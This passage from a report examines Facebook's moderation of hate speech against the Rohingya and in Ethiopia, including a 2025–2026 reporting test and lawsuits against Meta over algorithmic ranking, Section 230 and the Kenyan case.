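Human Rights Myanmar ran its study while Meta was making these changes. Many groups that had monitored Facebook in Myanmar had closed or moved on to other work after the military coup of February 2021, and there was little recent evidence. The researchers looked for public posts that international law would allow or require a state to restrict. They judged each post by the six tests of the UN's Rabat Plan: the context, the speaker's influence, the intent, the content, how far it spread and how likely it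 was to lead to harm.

The researchers found 612 such posts: 301 on Telegram, 232 on Facebook and 79 on TikTok. These numbers can't show which platform has the most hate speech, because the researchers did not take a random sample from each. They tested moderation in detail only on Facebook.

On Facebook, 57% of the posts targeted the Rohingya and 33% targeted Muslims in general. Three-quarters contained slurs or mockery, and 61% accused a whole group of being criminals, terrorists or a threat to security. Only 1% called for, justified or celebrated physical harm. The true share was higher, because the researchers immediately reported the most dangerous posts and left them out of the sample. The study therefore shows little about how Facebook handles direct incitement. The two or three such posts that remained in the sample were still online when the study ended.

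The researchers watched the 232 Facebook posts for a month without reporting them, and 132 disappeared. They then reported the other 100 from ordinary accounts inside Myanmar. Facebook removed 3 posts, rejected 89 reports and never answered the other 8. The researchers appealed all 89 rejections, which led Facebook to take action on 13 more posts. That left 84 posts online, or 36% of the original 232.

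Facebook did not necessarily remove all of the first 132 posts. It shows the same notice whether it has removed a post or the author has deleted it, so 57% is the most it can have removed before the researchers intervened. Even a figure near that would look far better than the 3–5% of hate speech that staff thought they were removing in 2021, but the two figures measure different things. Staff were estimating a share of all hate speech, while the researchers counted public posts that a keyword search could find, which are presumably also the easiest for software to find.

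The poor results from reporting need some caution too, because the 100 posts had already stayed up for a month. Facebook may have checked some of them and decided they were allowed, particularly under its looser 2025 rules. The researchers didn't publish the posts, to avoid spreading them further, so nobody else can check their judgement.

Facebook rejected most of the reports exactly 96 or 120 hours after receiving them, and most of the appeals after exactly 156 hours. Its decisions to remove posts showed no such pattern. Human Rights Myanmar suggests that the system may have been closing cases automatically at a deadline, perhaps without anyone reading them, but accepts that batch processing could have had the same effect. The median wait for an answer to a report was four days, about twice what activists had measured in 2017.

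The study contains no evidence of a coordinated campaign like the army's in 2017, and it can't show that the changes of January 2025 made things worse, because the researchers had no comparable count from before. They credit Facebook with disclosing more than its rivals. Telegram told them nothing about what happened to their reports. They were less fair in saying that Meta hadn't clearly explained why it now publishes its figures every six months instead of every three. Meta had said it was aligning them with reports that European law requires.

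The group had given up trying to measure amplification, but it observed that new accounts with no friends or browsing history quickly began to receive recommendations for discriminatory posts after searching for terms related to ethnicity, religion and similar characteristics. The researchers didn't test this systematically.

### Ethiopia at war again

*Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) reports that the truce that ended the Tigray war had collapsed by November 2026. Gathimba cites complaints from Meta's Ethiopian partners that staff had been complacent about the posts they flagged, but these date from the previous war and its aftermath, so they can't show how Facebook is handling the new fighting. Since the last war, Sama's reviewers have gone and Meta has narrowed what its software looks for, though the company says it has better tools for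 languages like Tigrinya. Repeating the Myanmar test in Amharic, Oromo and Tigrinya would show the net effect of these changes, but during a war the testers couldn't wait a month to report the posts.

### Growth, money or principle

Cost is the best explanation for the layoffs of 2022 and 2023, since Zuckerberg gave efficiency as the reason. A belief in open debate doesn't explain the end of CrowdTangle, because the tool let people see what others were saying in public. Cost seems a weaker explanation for the changes of January 2025, because rewriting the hate speech rules saves little money. Free-speech groups had wanted similar changes for years, but the timing and the move to Texas suggest that Meta also wanted to please the incoming government. No public document shows that Meta made the changes to raise engagement, though bringing back political posts may have that effect, since people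 react to them more than to other posts.

Meta's ranking decisions would be the best evidence of its motive for cutting back moderation. Free expression is a defensible reason to leave an insult to the Rohingya online, but a poor reason to recommend it to strangers, because the author can still speak if Facebook doesn't promote the post. If Meta stopped demoting likely hate speech in Myanmar when it stopped searching for it, and did so after tests showed that people visited more often without the demotions, it would again have put growth first. Its claim to be acting on principle would be much more convincing if it kept the demotions and accepted fewer visits.

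Error rates by language would also help. A company mainly worried about wrongful removals would want to know how often it makes them in Burmese and Amharic, and would keep enough staff who read those languages to find out. Meta's error figures cover only the United States or the whole world.

The most direct evidence would be a record of the decision, like the April 2020 memo about the reshare term. It would show what Zuckerberg considered in the weeks before January 2025 and whether anyone involved mentioned Myanmar.

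## 2021–2026: Lawsuits over Myanmar and Ethiopia

Lawsuits can force companies to hand over records of their decisions, which they rarely publish. Lawyers for American families and states showed juries Zuckerberg's emails about growth goals. Survivors of the violence in Myanmar have sued Meta in California, and survivors of the violence in Ethiopia have sued it in Kenya. Neither case has come to trial, and no court has yet examined whether Facebook's ranking caused harm in either country.

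### Publisher or product maker

In American law, a newspaper that prints a reader's libellous letter can be as liable for it as the reader. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services by forbidding courts to treat them as the publisher or speaker of what somebody else posted. Congress passed it after judges ruled that services that removed some offensive posts were liable for others they missed. Those rulings gave companies a reason not to moderate at all.

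Section 230 clearly covers hosting a hateful post or failing to remove it. Amplification is harder to classify. When Facebook puts a rumour at the top of someone's feed, it may be acting as a publisher, like an editor choosing a front page. But Facebook also designed and built the ranking software, and people can usually sue a manufacturer over a dangerous design.

American courts allow some design claims against online services. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the plaintiffs argued that a Snapchat filter showing users their speed encouraged dangerous driving. The case could go ahead because the danger came from the filter and didn't depend on what any other user had posted. The Rohingya plaintiffs needed the courts to treat Facebook's ranking the same way.

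### *Doe v. Meta*

In 2021 a woman who had fled Myanmar after the military detained her father filed a class action against Meta, according to MediaPost's *Court Urged To Reconsider Meta Liability Over Recommendations*. A second woman joined her, and both remain anonymous. They sought at least $150 billion, about three-quarters of Meta's 2025 revenue, on behalf of Rohingya refugees.

The women argued that Facebook was a defective product and that the company had been negligent. They said that from 2009 its algorithm had promoted whatever drew reactions, that hateful posts drew the most, and that the likes and comments encouraged people to write more of them. They also complained that Facebook had too few moderators who could handle posts from Myanmar and no way to report a post in Burmese.

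Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in California, dismissed the case because the women had sued about four years after the main attacks, and the time limit was two years. She didn't rule on Meta's Section 230 defense. The women appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), decided on 28 April, three Ninth Circuit judges upheld the dismissal but based it on Section 230 instead of lateness. A ruling on lateness would have blocked only late claims, but this one also blocks similar claims that refugees file on time. The law professor Eric Goldman wrote in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230* (2026) that the facts sounded like a straightforward Section 230 case and that he was surprised the lower court had never mentioned the law.

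### Why the judges treated ranking as publishing

Under the Ninth Circuit's three-part test, Section 230 applies if the defendant runs an online service, the claim would treat it as a publisher or speaker, and someone else supplied the content. Nobody disputed that Facebook was an online service.

On the publisher question, the judges followed *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*, a 2019 decision which held that a site acts as a publisher when it recommends groups to its users. They said it made no difference that the women called the ranking a design defect. The harm the women described came from what people had written, whereas a driver using the Snapchat filter could speed without seeing anyone else's post.

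On who supplied the content, the judges thought Facebook had not contributed to what made the posts unlawful. It gave users an empty box without telling them what to put in it, and its algorithm boosted anything that got reactions. The judges said the complaint did not plausibly claim that the algorithm had treated posts against the Rohingya differently from other posts.

The best-supported account of Facebook's ranking is that it favoured provocative posts, regardless of subject, as a side effect of pursuing engagement. That account helps Meta in the Ninth Circuit, because under it the algorithm counts as a neutral tool. Victims would have a much stronger legal case with evidence that Facebook had set out to promote hatred of the Rohingya, but nobody has produced any.

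The women also argued that the court should apply Myanmar's law to the question of immunity. Their expert could find no case in Myanmar about a social media company, and the judges found that neither of the two statutes he cited covered such companies' liability as publishers. The court therefore applied American law.

When a defendant asks a court to dismiss a case at the start, the judges assume that the plaintiff's plausible allegations are true and ask whether the law would provide a remedy. The judges therefore did not decide what had happened in Myanmar. The opinion's description of the algorithm comes from the complaint, so neither side can cite it as a finding.

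### Three judges who disliked the rule they applied

All three judges thought their court had stretched Section 230 too far, but they followed its earlier decisions because a panel of three can't overturn them. That normally takes a panel of 11.

Marsha Berzon, joined by William Fletcher, would otherwise have held that Section 230 did not bar the women's claims. She thought publishing meant deciding whether to run, withdraw or alter material. Recommending posts and introducing users to each other seemed to her closer to the work of a marketer or a matchmaker.

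Berzon found support in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about state laws that limited how platforms could moderate. The Court said that platforms make expressive choices when they apply their own standards to select and order posts, so the First Amendment protects those choices. The Third Circuit, another appeals court, then reasoned that if a feed is the platform's own speech, it can't also be somebody else's, so Section 230 doesn't cover it. It allowed a mother to sue TikTok over the death of her ten-year-old daughter, to whom the app had recommended videos of a choking challenge. Berzon wants the Ninth Circuit to follow the Third Circuit.

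Ryan Nelson, the third judge, pointed out that the argument has a gap, because the Supreme Court did not settle whether ranking posts simply to maximise engagement counts as expression. Facebook's feed in 2017 was much closer to that kind of ranking than to a newspaper's front page.

Nelson wanted a narrower law for a different reason. Courts traditionally distinguished publishers from distributors, such as booksellers, who were generally liable only if they knew or should have known what they were selling. Section 230 mentions publishers, and Nelson thinks his court was wrong to extend it to distributors. If his view prevailed, activists' warnings to Facebook from 2012 onwards could become important evidence of what the company knew.

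He still doubted that the women would win. In this area of law, a "product" is usually a physical object, and he was sceptical that Facebook qualified as a product. He also thought their case was the wrong one for changing the rule. He thought modern algorithms that learn each user's habits fall more clearly outside publishing, but he called the one in this case "antediluvian" and said it was not tailored to users.

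That description doesn't fit the Facebook that people in Myanmar were using in 2017. Facebook's EdgeRank formula was already tailored to each viewer in 2010, and the company had moved on to machine learning by about 2011. Berzon noted that the complaint itself described recommendations based on users' interests. The women's lawyers may have weakened their case by focusing on the 2009 version.

### The petition, and the claim that got away

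In May 2026 the women asked for a rehearing before 11 judges. Their lawyers argued that Section 230 shouldn't protect platforms that recommend dangerous posts to susceptible users, as MediaPost reported. The court told Meta to respond by 2 June, and the company said the court didn't need to revisit its reading of Section 230 (Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*). The court does not appear to have ruled on the petition by early December.

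Other Ninth Circuit judges are still following the same approach. On 3 November, in *Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026), a different panel rejected a woman's claim that Instagram's recommendations had connected sex traffickers with vulnerable people, and said that *Moody* had not overturned *Dyroff*.

But they let her pursue a complaint that Instagram had no adequate way to report trafficking and get a prompt response. They reasoned that improving a reporting tool doesn't necessarily require a company to monitor what users post. The decision isn't binding precedent, but it relied on a 2025 ruling against Twitter that is binding.

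The Rohingya women had made a similar complaint about reporting in Burmese. Their lawyers mentioned it only once in their opening brief and did not defend it in their reply to Meta, so the April panel treated it as abandoned. This damaged their case, because the evidence that Facebook neglected Myanmar is much better than the evidence about ranking.

The abandoned complaint alleged that people could report posts only in English "at all relevant times", but Facebook had a Burmese reporting tool by the end of 2014, well before the main attacks. A claim that Facebook ignored reports it received would have matched the evidence better. Sharif, the Rohingya educator, says he sent more than 100 reports.

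### Where design claims went further

In August 2026, Judge Gonzalez Rogers was also overseeing about 2,400 lawsuits accusing Meta and other companies of harming young Americans (Stanciuc, 2026, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*). The families, school districts and states suing say, among other things, that the apps encourage addictive use and fail to check users' ages. The judge found that Section 230 blocked a significant part of these claims, because many of the features at issue involved publishing other people's posts, but she let the rest proceed.

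Meta appealed without waiting for a trial. On 10 August, the Ninth Circuit held in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) that it did not yet have the power to hear the appeal. Courts allow early appeals over immunity from suit, which some officials have, because that protection is largely lost if its holder has to go through a trial first. The judges decided that Section 230 is only a defence against liability, which a company can raise on appeal if it loses at trial. They did not say which design features Section 230 covers.

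The digital rights group EFF thinks the ruling will hurt smaller services. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, warns of long and costly lawsuits over what users say. A small forum might well settle a case it would eventually have won. But trial judges can still dismiss claims at the start, as Gonzalez Rogers did with some of these claims. The ruling only prevents an automatic appeal when they refuse to dismiss.

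A trial over claims by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey began on 18 August. Meta had said in a court filing that the penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, a figure legal experts considered unlikely. Eight days into the trial, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories for up to $17.1 billion (News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026)). The judge soon approved the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

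Meta will pay the settlement over ten years. About 30% of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar protections and together paying the same amount, according to Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. Even the full sum would cost Meta less than 1% of its 2025 revenue each year.

The changes to Facebook and Instagram, listed in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), may matter more than the money. Users under 18 will have a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. They won't see how many likes a post has, and they can choose a feed that isn't personalised. An independent auditor will have wide access to the company's information.

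Meta must also answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. Activists testing the system in Myanmar have waited two to four days. The requirement shows that Meta can commit to a six-hour response when states force it to, but the announced terms do not cover users in other countries.

### Growth goals as evidence

The youth cases have produced the best public record of what Meta wanted from its users, including Zuckerberg's targets for time spent. In August, Arturo Béjar told the Oakland jury that Meta designed its products around how often and how long people used them, and that if users stepped away, Meta was "not going to make any money".

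This evidence makes it easier to believe that the company judged its feed in Myanmar and Ethiopia by the same measures, since Facebook ran one product for the whole world. But it is little help in establishing what happened next. A teenager who can't stop scrolling is harmed by her own use of the app, and a jury can look at her habits and health. To link Facebook's goals to a killing in Myanmar or Ethiopia, a court would need evidence for every step between them, including the ranking formula, a post, its readers and somebody who decided to attack, and most of the emails concern only the goals.

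The design features also differ. Endless scrolling or a late-night notification can keep a child awake whatever the posts are about, but a feed that spreads a call to murder is dangerous only because of the call. Claims about scrolling and notifications therefore have a better chance of getting past Section 230. The Los Angeles jury that found Meta and YouTube negligent was considering harm to a young user, and the states' case ended in a settlement, without a verdict on Meta's conduct.

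### The case in Kenya

Section 230 doesn't bind courts outside the United States. On 14 December 2022, Abrham Meareg and the Amnesty researcher Fisseha Tekle sued Meta in the High Court in Nairobi, joined by the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional rights group. Meareg's father was killed after Facebook posts accused him of aiding Tigrayan forces. The petitioners say that Meta's algorithms amplified hateful posts during the war in Ethiopia.

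Abrham told Goldberg (2026), in *Facebook Posts ‘Led To My Dad’s Murder’*, that he wants a public apology, a restitution fund, changes to Meta's algorithms and investment in its moderators. He says that eight days after the murder, Facebook sent him a message saying that the posts did break its rules. If the message is genuine, Meta would find it hard to argue that leaving them up was a reasonable judgement about a difficult case. It could still dispute that the posts led to the killing, or that its software had spread them.

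So far, Meta has mostly disputed where the case should be heard. It argued that it isn't subject to Kenyan law because it isn't registered in Kenya. It also said that the dispute was about a contract, because users accept Facebook's terms of service, which send disputes to American courts. Accepting that argument might have ended the case, because a California court would have applied Section 230 and probably reached the same result as in *Doe v. Meta*.

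In 2025 the High Court rejected these objections. Gathimba explains that the judge found jurisdiction because the content review centre was operating in Nairobi when the petition was filed. The timing helped the petitioners, since Sama stopped moderating for Facebook there three months later. The court also held that the case raised substantial questions about fundamental rights online, important enough to go before a bench of judges.

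Meta has appealed. Martha Dark of Foxglove, the legal non-profit supporting Abrham, said in October 2026 that she expected the Court of Appeal to rule "any day now". If Meta wins there, the Kenyan courts may never consider what Facebook did. Gathimba thinks Kenya's government has in effect sided with Meta because it wants outsourcing jobs.

The petitioners meanwhile asked the High Court to let them add new evidence, and the court scheduled a hearing on Meta's objections for 12 November 2026. There appears to be no public report of that hearing. Nearly four years after the petitioners filed the case, the judges have not heard the main arguments.

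### Facts, law and jurisdiction

The table lists separately what each court did, because people sometimes cite these cases together as if the courts had cleared or condemned Meta. It includes the International Court of Justice, whose genocide judgment was against Myanmar, not Meta.

| Case | Could the court hear it? | What it decided about the law | What it found about Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
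| *Doe v. Meta*, April 2026 | Yes | Section 230 bars the claims | Nothing; it assumed the allegations were true |
| Kenyan High Court, 2025 | Yes, though Meta has appealed | Nothing yet on whether Meta is liable | Nothing yet |
| Ninth Circuit on the youth cases, August 2026 | Not before a final judgment | Section 230 is a defence, not an immunity from suit | Nothing |
| Los Angeles jury, 2026 | Yes | Meta and YouTube were negligent | Harm to a young American user |
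| States' settlement, August 2026 | Yes; the trial had begun | Nothing, because the parties settled | Nothing |
| *The Gambia v. Myanmar*, November 2026 | Yes, against Myanmar only | Myanmar committed genocide | The army used it to spread hatred; nothing on ranking |

If the Kenyan petitioners keep their right to sue there, theirs will be the first of these cases in which a court directly considers whether ranking harmed people in a war. The record of "BDU Staff", the page that accused Meareg Amare, would be a good place to begin. Meta would need to say how many people saw the posts because they followed the page and how many saw them because the software put them in their feeds. The judges would then have to decide whether any of those readers took part in his murder. They would probably have to rely on witnesses in Bahir Dar, and Ethiopia is at war again.
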